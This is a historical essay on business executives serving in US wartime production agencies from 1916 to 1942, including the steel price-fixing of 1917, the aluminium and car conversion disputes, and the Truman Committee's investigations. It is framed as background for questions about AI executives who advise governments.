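# Industrialists in Wartime Government and AI Executives as Government Advisers

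## Why governments borrow executives and what can go wrong

In both world wars the United States government staffed the agencies that ran war production with business executives. People called them dollar-a-year men because the government paid each a nominal dollar a year, while their companies usually kept paying their salaries. An executive in this position has a conflict of interest, meaning that his private stake could influence a public decision, whether or not it does. The practice outlasted the wars. A 1962 law created the special government employee, a temporary official who works under lighter ethics rules than regular staff, and technology investors with that status have recently shaped policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments also want advice from the people who run frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Which safeguards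 worked on the earlier executives, which failed, and which would suit AI executives?

A standard problem is that an executive from a company that needs a scarce material helps decide who gets it. Sugar in early 1942 is a small example. The makers of explosives needed industrial alcohol, which distillers could produce from molasses or grain. Sugar was running short, and the War Production Board (WPB), the agency that directed American war production, controlled the supply. The head of its Alcohol Unit was Moffat, formerly of U.S. Industrial Alcohol. The Harvard Crimson's *Sweet and Sour* accused Moffat and others of trying to monopolise alcohol for explosives. It said that plants like those of his old firm could not run on grain and so took Cuban sugar that the liquor distillers would not have needed. This is only an accusation in a student newspaper, and the figure it gives for the diverted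 sugar, 1.3 billion tons, is absurd. Hostetter (2004), in *Sugar Allies*, a thesis on wartime sugar rationing, puts the allotment of the whole American Sugar Refining Company at 688,723 short tons.

### Why borrow them at all

To ration sugar sensibly, officials need to know which plants can run on grain, how much stock a bottler needs to stay open, and which claims of hardship are bluffs. Hostetter recounts that Hershey, the chocolate maker, argued that holding its December 1941 sugar use to the level of a year earlier would shut its plant for two weeks and make more than 4,000 employees suffer over the holidays. A career civil servant would have had trouble judging that claim. Someone who had run a chocolate factory could probably have judged it quickly, but might also have had friends, and perhaps shares, in the business.

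The executive can also start at once. A government needs years to train its own specialists, but a shortage of sugar or copper does damage within months.

Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, said he could not do without the dollar-a-year men, who took a symbolic dollar from the government while, in Time's words, "still drawing industry's thousands". According to Glotzer (1942), a Trotskyist writer who despised the arrangement, Nelson's reason was that nobody could recruit such people by asking them to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year. Glotzer replied that the private incomes seemed to be what was irreplaceable.

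The criticism is unfair, but it identifies a real weakness in Nelson's argument, which mixes a claim about skill with a claim about money. If few people can do the job, the government has to recruit them wherever they work. If they are only unwilling to work for $10,000, the government could pay them more, and they would then depend on it alone for their income. Legislatures rarely approve corporate salaries for officials, especially at short notice. This explains why states keep borrowing executives, but not whether keeping them on their companies' payrolls is harmless.

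### Four harms

Suppose the students had the outline right. What would Moffat actually have done wrong?

He might have been steering, which means using public office to send contracts, materials or permissions to his old firm. This is the harm people usually have in mind. When Senator Harry Truman proposed an investigation of defence contracts in 1941, he warned against awarding them "on the basis of friendship or political affiliation", according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. His speech led to the Truman Committee, the Senate body that investigated the defence programme. An official can steer without a bribe or even a contract, by delaying a competitor's application or setting a technical specification that only one plant can meet.

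Or he might have favoured molasses distillers over grain distillers, without caring about U.S. Industrial Alcohol in particular. Such industry favouritism is harder to spot because no single firm comes out ahead of its rivals. Sugar rationing, for example, worked largely by classes of user. In March 1942 the WPB put soft drinks and candy in a class that could use 70 per cent of its 1941 sugar, Hostetter reports, while sugar in goods for the Army and Navy was exempt. The exemption was open to other manufacturers too, so it was not a private favour to Coca-Cola. Time noted in 1942 that shares in Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola were both close to their highest prices of the year, with huge military shipments all made from unrationed sugar. The armed forces wanted the drinks, so this does not prove that anyone in office arranged the exemption for the industry's sake. But an official on loan from one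 cola company could have favoured his industry by writing the same rule, which would have moved sugar towards the trade that paid him while treating his employer's main rival exactly as well as his employer.

A third risk is that the official misuses inside information. From December 1941, federal production officials required companies that took delivery of sugar to report their suppliers, the quantities and dates of their deliveries, their current stocks and anything they resold. Anyone from the industry who handled those forms would have known how long each competitor could keep its lines running. He would also have known in advance about cuts in the quotas, which is useful to a company deciding whether to stock up. Such misuse differs from steering because the official can make every public decision well and still do the damage afterwards, when he returns to his company knowing his rivals'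 figures.

Last, Moffat might have spent his working life making alcohol from molasses and honestly believed that this was the way to make it in bulk. This problem can be called industry outlook. The Truman Committee described it in its report of January 1942, which *What the Truman Report Revealed* (Howe, 1942) quotes at some length. The committee wrote that the dollar-a-year men "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached as managers" on competition from government, taxation, who should finance new plants, and how much profit a war contract should carry. A company manager will have held firm views on these large public questions for years before he joins the government, so the public can get his industry's answers even if he is honest and gains nothing.

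### The remedies, and the harm they miss

The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, a 2015 guide written for Congress, groups the main American remedies for conflicts of interest into disclosure, disqualification and divestiture.

Disclosure means reporting assets, income, debts and outside positions so that others can see where a conflict might lie. Nearly 30,000 federal officials had to file detailed public reports when the guide came out. Disqualification, now usually called recusal, means staying out of a decision in which one has a stake. It is the main remedy in the American statutes, and breaking the rule is a crime. Divestiture means selling or giving up the asset that creates the conflict. No general American law requires it, but ethics officers can require it in particular cases.

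A waiver is written permission to take part in a matter despite having a financial stake in it. It protects the public only to the extent that someone must sign it and give reasons that others can read.

Cooling-off periods restrict what officials may do in the private sector for a time after they leave government. For some American appointees the period is one to two years, according to an article by Rizzi, Borden and Holman reprinted in Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design*, a collection of documents on government ethics law. These limits address the influence that the hope of a future job may have on an official, and they make what the official has learned less current by the time a company can use it.

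The remaining remedy is to separate advice from decision, so that the executive supplies facts and options and someone without a stake chooses. In the sugar case, Moffat would have explained how much molasses each kind of plant could use in a month, and another official would have divided the supply. How well this works depends on the second official's ability to check the adviser's claims, because if no other official understands distilling, the adviser in effect makes the decision.

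Each of these measures also makes executives harder to recruit, since someone who must publish his finances or sell his shares may decline the job. The Senate committee that worked on the 1978 disclosure law expected disclosure to deter people whose finances "would not bear up to public scrutiny", and it counted that as a benefit. That reasoning is fair for dishonest candidates, but it applies less to an honest engineer with most of his savings in company stock.

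These remedies do little about industry outlook. A disclosure form lists shares and salaries but not the official's opinions, though it does show where the official used to work. Divestiture doesn't change what the official believes. Recusal means staying out of particular decisions, but an outlook affects all of them. An executive who recused himself from every matter on which his career had shaped his views would have nothing left to do, because the government recruited him for that experience.

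American law recognises that bias can be innocent. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the Supreme Court said that impaired judgement can occur in "even the most well-meaning men". But the Court was speaking of men whose own economic interests were at stake in the business before them, and the main rule does not apply to an official without such a stake. Some regulations cover former employers, but only for a limited time and generally only in matters where the old employer is a party. Under rules like these, Moffat might have had to stand aside from an application by U.S. Industrial Alcohol, but he could still have written the order that settled what every distiller in the country would use.

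Howe pressed this point against the Truman Committee. By his account, the committee recommended only that the dollar-a-year men cut their ties with their companies. Howe answered that even then they would go on handling the affairs of the same class of firms, expect those firms to employ them again, and think as they had before. He was writing for a revolutionary paper and wanted to abolish private ownership of industry, so no reform of this kind would have satisfied him. His argument doesn't depend on his politics, but it treats two influences as one. The expectation of a job after the war is a financial motive, which limits on later employment can weaken, while the habit of mind isn't financial. Howe also underestimates the effect of resigning. If a salary can bend the judgement of honest men, as the Court thought, then ending it should reduce the bias somewhat.

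Everybody has an outlook, including generals, career officials and professors, and nobody proposes that they recuse themselves for it. An industry's outlook is probably dangerous in government mainly when it goes unopposed because all the advisers who understand the subject learned it in the same few companies. If so, the remedy is to include advisers who learned it elsewhere, which rules about an individual's finances cannot ensure.

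### Four capacities of service

How many of these rules apply to an executive depends on the capacity in which he serves.

A regular official works mainly for the government and has the heaviest obligations, including limits on outside income. A temporary official, called a special government employee in American law, serves for at most 130 days in any 365 and may keep an outside job, which makes the status both attractive and dangerous. He is still bound by many of the same prohibitions, including the bans on direct conflicts of interest and on acting on non-public information.

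Members of an advisory committee give advice as a group but do not make decisions. This arrangement offers some protection against an industry outlook, provided the members have different backgrounds. A committee drawn from a single industry gives its shared opinion more authority than any one member could. Rules on who may serve are therefore also a safeguard. In 2010 the Obama administration formalised a policy of keeping registered lobbyists off such committees.

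The outsider has no government appointment. In 1942 Benjamin Oehlert, Coca-Cola's lawyer, sent officials repeated memos asking for a better sugar classification. He insisted that the company wanted no preferential treatment, and suggested that the government take the sugar from makers of candy and baked goods instead. Hostetter reports that the officials did not change the classification. Oehlert's arguments were at least easy to discount, because everyone who read his memos knew that Coca-Cola was paying him.

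Ethics rules may not cover an outsider who advises a decision-maker as a trusted friend. Open Casebook reprints a 1977 Justice Department opinion about a "Mr. A", who advised President Carter by telephone almost every day on a wide range of policy. The department's lawyers concluded that these talks did not make him a government employee, any more than the president's talks with Mrs. Carter made her one. In their view, he became an employee only for his work on a particular social issue, where he had begun to call and chair meetings of agency staff. He could keep advising the president daily on everything else without being subject to ethics rules.

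Contractors can be in a similar position. Rizzi and his co-authors cite Dan Jester, a Treasury contractor who was a key negotiator in the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG while he had substantial holdings in Goldman Sachs, a bank exposed to AIG's possible default. They argue that an employee with those holdings could not have taken part. They consider basing the rules on the work a person does rather than on their title, so that anyone who advises a decision-maker on a given matter would meet the same standard. But they expect that defining and policing all those activities would be a daunting administrative burden.

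## The First World War and the first dollar-a-year men, 1916 to 1936

The dollar salary grew out of a rule about unpaid overtime. Federal agencies that were short of money used to press employees to volunteer extra work. The employees would later ask Congress for the missing pay, and Congress often felt morally obliged to provide it. In 1884 Congress therefore barred agencies from accepting voluntary service, according to *Recess Appointment of Sam Fox*, a Government Accountability Office (GAO) legal opinion. The version of the ban in force in 1917 came from acts of 1905 and 1906, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2012).

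People could still work for the government without pay if they were properly appointed. In 1913 Attorney General George Wickersham, in an opinion on a retired army officer who was to run an Indian school, distinguished voluntary service from what he called gratuitous service. The Justice Department's lawyers still follow this distinction. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's *Appointment of Uncompensated Special Attorneys Under 28 U.S.C. § 515* (2012), an unpaid worker needs a regular appointment to a post for which Congress has not set a minimum salary. If Congress has set one, the appointee cannot waive it.

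So in many posts an executive could lawfully have served without a salary. A dollar a year probably appealed because it made clear that he held an appointment and could claim nothing more. For much the same reason, the Office of Legal Counsel advises the department to get a written agreement from lawyers who work for it unpaid.

The company's salary was harder to justify. On 3 March 1917, about a month before the United States entered the war, Congress forbade officials to receive any salary "in connection with" their government services from anyone but the government, with an exception for state and local money. Congress had in mind an earlier set of dollar-a-year men at the Bureau of Education. These full-time staff took a dollar from the government and the rest of their pay from private organisations, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Report to the President and to Congressional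 Committees* (2006). Senator George Chamberlain complained that they could use free government postage to spread their sponsors' views. The rule is still in the federal criminal code, in altered form.

Read plainly, the law also covered a steel executive on loan to Washington. The way around it was to treat the company's money as pay for the executive's old job. Attorney General Robert Jackson made this argument in a 1940 opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *History of Government Ethics*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wanted to lend the Navy a professor who knew how to protect ships from magnetic mines, and to keep paying him a reduced salary. Jackson saw no objection. He reasoned that such payments belonged to the former employment and the leave from it, so they were not connected with the government work in the sense the law meant. A company could make the same argument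 about a vice-president it lent to the government.

The distinction is thin, because MIT meant to set the professor's pay high enough for him to do the Navy's work without financial sacrifice, and a supplement to a government salary does the same thing. But by the reasoning behind the distinction, company pay did not bar an executive from office, so any protection had to come from rules about what he did once he was there.

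### Sellers on the buying side

In August 1916 Congress created the Council of National Defense, a committee of six cabinet secretaries, to plan for a war the country had not yet joined. It had an unpaid Advisory Commission of seven, among them the railway president Daniel Willard, Howard Coffin of the Hudson Motor Car Company, the Wall Street financier Bernard Baruch and the trade unionist Samuel Gompers. When the country entered the war, the government had no other body ready to organise industry. According to Koistinen (1967), in *The "Industrial-Military Complex" in Historical Perspective*, businessmen played a large part in the mobilisation because too few officials had economic knowledge and managerial experience.

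The Council's committees worked trade by trade. According to *Government Control Over Prices* (Garrett, Lubin and Stewart, 1920), an official history, the committee on supplies got the army and navy to stop their normal practice of advertising for bids. Advertisements for enormous quantities would have pushed prices up, and middlemen who heard of a coming purchase would secure options on the goods and then quote them to the government at a higher price. But open bidding had also limited what any one seller could charge. The committee replaced it with direct dealing, helped by subcommittees drawn from the cotton, wool, shoe, leather and canning trades. Baruch's committee on raw materials had similar subcommittees for materials from alcohol to zinc. Men from each industry told the government how much the industry could supply and how best to buy its goods.

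These committees could get bargains for the government. As early as March 1917, Baruch's committee arranged for it to buy 45 million pounds of copper at under 17 cents a pound, when the market price was 35 cents. This is hard to call profiteering, but the sacrifice was small, because the sale came to about 2.4 per cent of the nearly 1.9 billion pounds that American producers turned out that year. Garrett and colleagues thought that such deals mattered most because they gave both the government and the trade confidence in jointly set prices.

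That confidence did not last long when it came to coal. Francis Peabody, a coal operator who led the Council's coal committee, worked out prices with the interior secretary, Franklin Lane. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, repudiated them, and in August the president set his own prices.

Congress argued about the committees in the summer of 1917. Senator Chamberlain's military affairs committee later examined the alleged conflicts of interest at length and, according to Koistinen, gave particular attention to the committee on supplies.

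### Section 3 and the two kinds of committee

In August 1917 Congress passed the Lever Act, formally *An Act To provide further for the national security and defense*, which mainly dealt with food and fuel. Section 2 let the president accept unpaid services. Section 3 restricted what these volunteers could do and applied to government purchases of every kind.

The law covered anyone acting for the United States, paid or voluntary, "including an advisory capacity", so it applied even to committee members who held no office. A member could not urge a contracting officer to buy from a company where he was an officer or stockholder, or take part in awarding such a contract. He could recommend one, or let his committee recommend one, only after disclosing in writing any financial interest he had in it. A wilful offender faced a fine of up to $10,000, five years in prison, or both.

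These were serious rules against steering business to one's own firm, but they did much less to prevent favouring a whole industry. As worded, section 3 dealt with contracts, which did not include a price set for every steelmaker in the country or a decision about which customers a mill must serve first. An executive could help with both without having to fill in a disclosure.

The Council had created the War Industries Board in July 1917 to bring the government's industrial work together, and the board took over the old committees. It became independent of the Council in May 1918, two months after Baruch became its chairman. By then it was dividing the committees' work between government commodity sections and industry war service committees. Each commodity section had a chief who worked for the board and other members from the army, the navy and other purchasing agencies. The war service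 committees supplied information and argued for their trades. Sellers could still advise the government, but they did so openly as sellers, as Coca-Cola's lawyer did in his 1942 memos about sugar.

The people on the government side were still mostly businessmen. Baruch recruited from the companies that the board regulated, according to a Macmillan textbook. *War Industries Board*, a historical account on the e-book service Perlego, describes section staff as businessmen on temporary government service and concludes that the board "inextricably combined public and private interests". Many of the sections were the early trade committees in a new form. Garrett and colleagues report this as ordinary administrative history and do not suggest that it might be awkward.

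### Setting the price of steel

Steel was the largest test of these arrangements. Army, navy and shipbuilding officials all needed it, as did the Allies. The average price of steel products in April 1917 was 3.4 times what it had been in the year before the European war, and by July it was 4.35 times, according to *The Steel Industry and Price-Fixing During World War I* (Cuff and Urofsky, 1970).

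On 21 September 1917, after section 3 had become law, 65 senior steel executives came to Washington to meet the War Industries Board. Judge Robert Lovett was its acting chairman, and Baruch handled raw materials. Elbert Gary of U.S. Steel spoke for the executives. U.S. Steel, Bethlehem and Midvale together made close to two-thirds of the industry's output.

At about ten in the morning the board asked the industry's executives what prices they considered proper, then adjourned until four so that the executives could confer. In the afternoon industry committees on ore, coke and pig iron presented their proposals, and Charles Schwab of Bethlehem gave figures for steel. The board then left the room so that the steelmakers could settle on prices. Gary, Schwab and a third executive brought out a list that the industry would accept, and the board took the matter to President Wilson, who announced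 the prices three days later.

The table uses figures from Garrett and colleagues, with Schwab's price for plates converted from $85.30 a gross ton (2,240 pounds). All prices are in dollars.

| Product | Average, 1911–14 | Peak, summer 1917 | Industry's figure, 21 September | Fixed price, 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore, gross ton | 3.15 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.05 |
| Coke, net ton | 2.05 | 13.42 | 6.50; Gary accepted 6.00 | 6.00 |
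| Pig iron, gross ton | 14.90 | 52.50 | 35.00, or 30.00 with coke at 6.00 | 33.00 |
| Steel plates, 100 lb | 1.32 | 9.00 | 3.81 | 3.25 |

The pig iron price is the most revealing. The industry's committee said that $30 would be fair if the board held coke to $6. The board did so, but allowed $33 for the iron. There was an argument for the extra $3, since many furnaces had already contracted for coke at higher prices. But Samuel Vauclain, who ran the board's production committee, had suggested lowering the price in steps to $30 by April 1918, when the expensive materials would be used up. He believed that every blast furnace could make a fair profit at $30. The price fell only to $32 in April 1918, and was back at $33 by late September.

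The board did better on plates. Schwab's figure included a 15 per cent profit, and if his costs were right, the fixed price of about $73 a ton would have left him roughly breaking even. Yet Cuff and Urofsky, citing a later Federal Trade Commission study, report that Bethlehem and the other companies outside U.S. Steel averaged 24 per cent a year on their investment after taxes. These companies also sold many other products, so this doesn't prove that Schwab padded his costs, but it is a reason to want cost figures from someone other than the seller. The government already had some from an inquiry into steel costs that the commission had just finished, and many people thought the results justified far bigger price cuts.

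All buyers escaped the summer's prices, including the Allies and private customers, because the board insisted on the same terms for everyone. They saved less than it appeared, since most steel was being delivered under older contracts and few customers had ever paid the July peak. The board also overstated its cut in the price of pig iron, announcing a reduction from $58 when the trade journal *Iron Age* put the recent price at $50 or less. The companies gained more clearly. U.S. Steel made over half a billion dollars after tax in the war years and averaged a return of more than 15 per cent on its investment, although officials had proposed a limit of 12. Both sides had said that taxes would recover any excess, but inexperienced collectors and chaotic company accounts prevented this, even with rates as high as 70 per cent.

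Much of this profit would have arisen even if no official had had a conflict of interest. The government wanted all the furnaces running, and the pig iron committee had defended $35 as the price at which 90 per cent of them could make money. A single price high enough for high-cost furnaces gave low-cost ones a windfall. The Federal Trade Commission had a plan for pooling, and in March 1918 the price negotiators considered one that would have given both large and small producers a reasonable profit, but it found little support. The procedure is more open to criticism, because the sellers wrote the first draft of the prices and the board had little to threaten them with. The board had resolved to take over the mills if they refused to cooperate, but Baker had told Wilson in May that neither Congress nor the public would accept federal control of the industry.

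After the September meeting, the American Iron and Steel Institute, the industry's trade association, replaced the steel committees left over from the Council. The institute's committees had no part in awarding contracts, so the separation was real on that point, but the president had fixed only basic prices and left the industry to work out thousands of others from them. The institute's price schedule filled 150 pages, and the institute also did most of the enforcing. In other trades, Garrett and colleagues say, commodity chiefs "again and again" reached informal agreements that in practice often settled the price.

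Cuff and Urofsky call the result in steel a "pragmatic accommodation", and their account makes the formal split between buyers and sellers look shallow. Gary spoke for the industry throughout the war, whatever the committees were called. Steel companies had mostly followed U.S. Steel's prices since 1903, and this private form of price control made the government's version easy to run. The split could stop a man from voting himself a contract, but it could not create officials who understood steel and were independent of the steel companies.

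The government came closer to that in March 1918, when Wilson appointed a separate price-fixing committee. Robert Brookings, a businessman, chaired it, and its other members included the economist Frank Taussig, a Federal Trade commissioner, a college president, a labour representative and a former governor of Virginia. The committee was somewhat tougher. That month it disregarded the industry's cost sheets, saying they reflected an abnormal winter, and refused to guarantee prices for six months instead of three. But the important steel prices were already six months old, and the committee changed few of them.

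### The inquiries

From 1919 to 1921, a House committee under William Graham examined the War Department's spending. In 1925 the Federal Trade Commission published the steel companies' wartime profits. By 1931 a War Policies Commission was holding hearings on how to take the profit out of war altogether. Time's *War Without Profit (Cont'd)* reported that Baruch's proposal drew the most attention. He wanted the president to freeze all prices on the day a war began. A freeze would have spared officials an opening negotiation like the one over steel, though they might still have had to negotiate when a company asked for a higher price.

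The Senate's special committee on the munitions industry, which Gerald Nye of North Dakota chaired from 1934 to 1936, did more than any of the others to make the wartime system public. Its hearings listed the business connections and sources of income of the War Industries Board's principal officials. The committee also printed the minutes of the Council, the board and their committees, including the U.S. Senate's *Munitions industry. Part 3, Minutes of the Price Fixing Committee* (1936). The public could now see who had attended the meetings and who had been paying them, but about eighteen years had passed and it was too late to object. The hearings also spread the belief that arms makers and bankers had pushed the country into the war for money, which minutes about matters such as pig iron could not support.

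That belief was still strong when the government began planning for the next war and turned to the same companies. On the eve of the war in Europe, Time reported that a new civilian committee would advise on mobilisation. Its members included U.S. Steel chairman Edward Stettinius, Walter Gifford of AT&T and Robert Wood of Sears, Roebuck. Gifford had worked for the Council of National Defense in 1917, and Wood had struggled to find steel as a government purchasing officer. The foreword to the War Production Board's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946) describes the 1916 act as "long dormant" when President Roosevelt used it in May 1940 to start organising industry again.

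## Rearmament and the Truman Committee's attack, 1940 to January 1942

Roosevelt used the 1916 law because he did not want to ask Congress for a new one in an election year. The army and navy had their own plan, which would have put a single administrator with vast powers in charge of mobilisation. According to *Preparing for Defense*, a chapter of the government's 1946 official history, Roosevelt rejected the plan partly because it assumed the country was already at war, and partly because he would have found such an administrator hard to control.

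Instead, on 28 May 1940, he announced seven advisers, who became known as the National Defense Advisory Commission. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, took industrial production, and Edward Stettinius of U.S. Steel took raw materials. Sidney Hillman, a trade union leader, took employment, and the economist Leon Henderson took prices. The other three dealt with farming, transport and consumers. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, from the same history, says that very few national figures had a reputation for rising above their own class or group. Appointing spokesmen for rival groups was a partial safeguard, because it at least gave the impression that no group had a special advantage.

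The commission's seven members were formally only advisers. Within months they were also making decisions, though no one had chosen to abandon the separation between advice and decision. The commission was approving military contracts and reviewing applications for tax relief that let companies write off the cost of new defence plants faster than usual.

### From advice to command

In January 1941 Roosevelt moved the commission's production work to a proper agency, the Office of Production Management. Knudsen became director general and, under Roosevelt's order, ran it "in association with" Hillman, the associate director general. Both sat on its governing council with the secretaries of war and the navy. Its instructions, reprinted in *Coordinating the War Agencies*, were to "formulate and execute" whatever measures would speed up and regulate defence production. It also held the president's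 power to make manufacturers fill army and navy orders first. On 31 May Congress widened the president's power so that he could also divide scarce materials among civilian users, deciding, for example, whether aluminium went into juke boxes or saucepans.

Hillman balanced Knudsen at the top, but business and industry supplied most of the people in the other key posts, according to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*. Career civil servants and people from universities and research institutes gathered in a rival agency, the Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, which Henderson headed from April 1941. His staff could decide how civilian users should share the materials left over from defence, but only the Office of Production Management could give orders to a steel mill, and its officials disliked carrying out Henderson's programmes.

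Roosevelt tried to end the quarrel on 28 August 1941 by placing a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board above the Office of Production Management. Vice-President Henry Wallace chaired it. The other members were Knudsen, Hillman, Henderson, the two service secretaries and Harry Hopkins, who supervised aid to the allies. The board estimated how much of each material the country needed and set the policy for dividing it, which the Office of Production Management carried out. Knudsen was now the only manufacturer among seven members. Donald Nelson, a Sears, Roebuck executive who had been running defence purchasing, became the board's executive director. He still worked under Knudsen at the Office of Production Management, but his new post perhaps placed him above Knudsen.

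The change in membership affected decisions. The old council had leaned towards the army and navy, which did not want to give up materials for Russia. In November the navy secretary opposed sending aluminium there, arguing that Germany might soon overrun the Russian factories. The new board sent it anyway and suggested that the navy use another material for warship furniture. The board was following Roosevelt's explicit instructions, so the change in membership doesn't fully explain the decision. But the service secretaries evidently thought membership mattered, because that month they proposed a higher committee that the armed services would have dominated. Roosevelt rejected the proposal.

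None of these reorganisations made executives give up their company pay. Some executives didn't take even a dollar from the government and served "without compensation" (WOC), and their companies could keep paying them too.

### Aluminium

Aluminium made up more than half the weight of an aeroplane, and in May 1941 the Truman Committee found that the country was producing far too little for the planes it needed. Until then Alcoa, the Aluminum Company of America, had been the only American maker of new aluminium, so officials had no other producer to ask whether supply would be adequate. Alcoa also had a reason to reassure them, since the government might respond to a shortage by paying for new plants and letting a competitor run them.

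Truman objected to the committee of company representatives that controlled the allocation of the ore. Some of their companies wanted aluminium for purposes other than aircraft. *A New “Truman” Investigative Committee* (2006), in which the House Appropriations Committee's Democratic staff argued for a similar inquiry into contracts in Iraq, quotes his remark that the allocation committee seemed to represent du Pont, General Motors and others with the most at stake. He said that a man in that position "makes the decision for his own welfare and benefit".

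This was a plain conflict of interest, though Truman's remark includes no example of a bad decision that resulted from it. A biased committee could send scarce metal to the wrong factory, but the conflict cannot explain the shortage itself, because metal would have been scarce under an impartial committee too.

The Levin Center's *Harry Truman and the Investigation of Waste, Fraud, and Abuse in WWII* reports a more serious accusation. It says the committee found that Alcoa and Standard Oil intentionally slowed the development of substitutes or created artificial shortages. It does not specify which company did which, and the best-known complaint against Standard Oil concerned synthetic rubber, so it is hard to tell how much of the charge applies to Alcoa.

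The evidence of bad government planning is much more specific. The army and navy's mobilisation plan estimated that the military would need less than 500 million pounds of aluminium for two years of maximum effort with an army of four million. By August 1941, staff at the Office of Production Management expected it to need considerably more than a billion. The plan's figure for copper was 25,000 tons, while the new estimate was nearly a million. The plan overestimated the need for silk, at 13 million pounds compared with a new estimate of three million. The same staff described most of the navy's estimates as guesswork.

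Even if Alcoa had described its capacity honestly, officials would have compared it with an estimate less than half the real requirement, and might well have decided that there was enough aluminum.

Industry and the Advisory Commission also worried that new plants, especially those for raw materials, would sit idle if the country stayed out of the war. This was a reasonable belief in 1940, but it was also profitable for a monopolist, so we can't tell from the belief alone whether a given executive was sincere.

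Weak planning probably caused most of the aluminium shortage, and Alcoa's monopoly made the mistake harder to catch because no rival producer could contradict the company. The government's investment in new aluminium plants after the committee's investigation fits this explanation, since new plants would have helped whatever Alcoa's motives were.

The case against the copper, lead and zinc producers was more direct. The committee found in its January 1942 report, summarised in Glotzer's *The Truman and Vinson Reports*, that they had held back increases in production to get better prices. The government then signed contracts that allowed 42 per cent more for copper and 33 per cent more for zinc, even though the metal companies' profits for the first nine months of 1941 were 30 per cent higher than a year earlier. This looks like deliberate self-interest, but a seller with a scarce product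 can hold out for a higher price without having a representative in government, as the steelmakers had shown in 1917.

### Cars

The car industry was the biggest metalworking industry in the country, and in 1941 it was still mostly making cars. Henderson's agency was responsible for civilian supply, but it wanted to cut civilian production to free factories and metal for defence. It quarrelled with the Office of Production Management about cars more than anything else. In August the government announced cuts in car production that would take effect by 30 November. Limits on refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and metal office furniture followed in the autumn, and on 21 October officials banned copper from most civilian products.

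These orders reduced civilian output without converting the car plants to arms production. The conference on converting the industry entirely to war production opened on 5 January 1942, four weeks after Pearl Harbor, according to *Victory* (1942), an official bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management. The Office of Production Management formed a joint subcommittee from its industry and labour advisory committees to work on the conversion. On 6 January Roosevelt called for 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks within the year.

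The carmakers had a motive to delay converting their plants. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors together earned $431 million in the first nine months of 1941, compared with $408 million in 1940 and $296 million in 1939, according to the Truman Committee's figures. Defence spending was stimulating civilian production, and a company that converted its plant would have had to stop making a product that was selling very well. If the government paid for a separate arms factory, the company could keep its car business and also run the new plant at a profit. The committee charged that large companies wanted this arrangement and that the dollar-a-year men thought it only natural.

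Knudsen's own conduct fits the charge less well. In mid-September 1941 he reminded the War Department that he had repeatedly called its programme for anti-tank guns and other ordnance inadequate, and he insisted on higher targets. According to *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, the senior people in his office had much higher estimates of defence needs than the army and navy did, and the doubters were among their subordinates. This counts against the idea that General Motors had planted a man in Washington to hold back rearmament. It doesn't fully clear him on cars, because he could have wanted many more guns and still wanted new factories built to make them.

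Many people outside the agency shared these doubts. On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives voted by only 203 to 202 to keep drafted soldiers in the army beyond their first year. Carmakers who expected peace were no more unreasonable than half the House, and Roosevelt would have had trouble closing their assembly lines that summer however good his officials were.

He had also split the authority badly. Henderson's staff wanted the cuts but could not order them, while the officials who could came largely from industry and resisted. A car plant also could not usefully convert until the army knew what it wanted the plant to make, and if Knudsen was right about the ordnance programme, the army often didn't know. Defence production was 26 per cent higher in October than in August, when Roosevelt reorganised the agencies, but the official history warns against treating the reorganisation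 as the cause.

Even so, the suspicion of industry bias is stronger here than with aluminium, because Henderson's people faced the same war news and uncertainty as the businessmen but pressed for conversion months earlier. They had motives too, since criticising a rival agency could help them take over its work. But they turned out to be right, and they had no careers in the industry they wanted to cut back.

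### How a small committee got results

Truman first proposed his investigation in a Senate speech on 10 February 1941. He had once owned a small business, and he worried that defence contracts would make big companies bigger while small ones went without work. The Senate approved the committee on 1 March, giving it seven members and $15,000 to monitor defence spending, for which Congress had already voted more than $10.5 billion.

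The committee began with army camps, whose costs it could check fairly easily. At Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania, an estimate of $125,000 had grown more than tenfold. The committee also found that the average cost per soldier was $684 at 29 camps where the government repaid the builder's costs and added a fee, compared with $380 at 17 camps built for a fixed price. The army accepted the committee's recommendations for later camps, and one of the army's own generals put the saving at $250 million, as Time reported in 1943. By the autumn of 1941 the Senate had raised the committee's budget to $50,000 and its membership to ten.

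Truman hired Hugh Fulton as chief counsel. Fulton was a 32-year-old Justice Department prosecutor recommended by Jackson, the attorney general. According to Drummond's *Keeping Watch on the Home Front*, Fulton asked beforehand whether the inquiry would be a whitewash, and Truman promised to proceed regardless of the consequences. Fulton then recruited mostly young lawyers and investigators. The staff stayed small, with only 12 investigators and 18 clerks and stenographers even in March 1943.

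Such a small staff could not audit the whole defence programme, so it relied on tips. Truman appealed on the radio for information, and thousands of citizens wrote in. The committee could then follow up a letter by subpoenaing a company's records. Later in the war, for example, a foreman at a Carnegie-Illinois steel plant wrote that his employer was falsifying inspection results. The staff thought he sounded like a crackpot until the shipbuilder Henry Kaiser blamed the company's steel for a ship that had broken apart. Three investigators visited the foreman, who showed them the doctored records in his kitchen. They then toured the plant, confirmed what they had seen, and produced their subpoenas. When the company put pressure on Truman, he refused to discuss the matter until he had talked to his own people.

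Reports from people in factories are a much better way of finding misconduct than asking officials to declare their interests, but they only reveal what someone on the factory floor can see, such as faulty steel and padded bills. They could not reveal that an official in Washington had unconsciously favoured the large companies.

The committee also protected itself from charges of partisanship. It started with five Democrats and two Republicans, and Truman resisted pressure from Roosevelt to fill it with loyal New Dealers. The members went through each draft point by point in Truman's office and settled every disagreement before they left. All 51 of the committee's reports over seven years were unanimous. When a Republican senator asked in August 1941 who was to blame for the poor organisation of defence, Truman, a loyal Democrat, conceded that the White House was.

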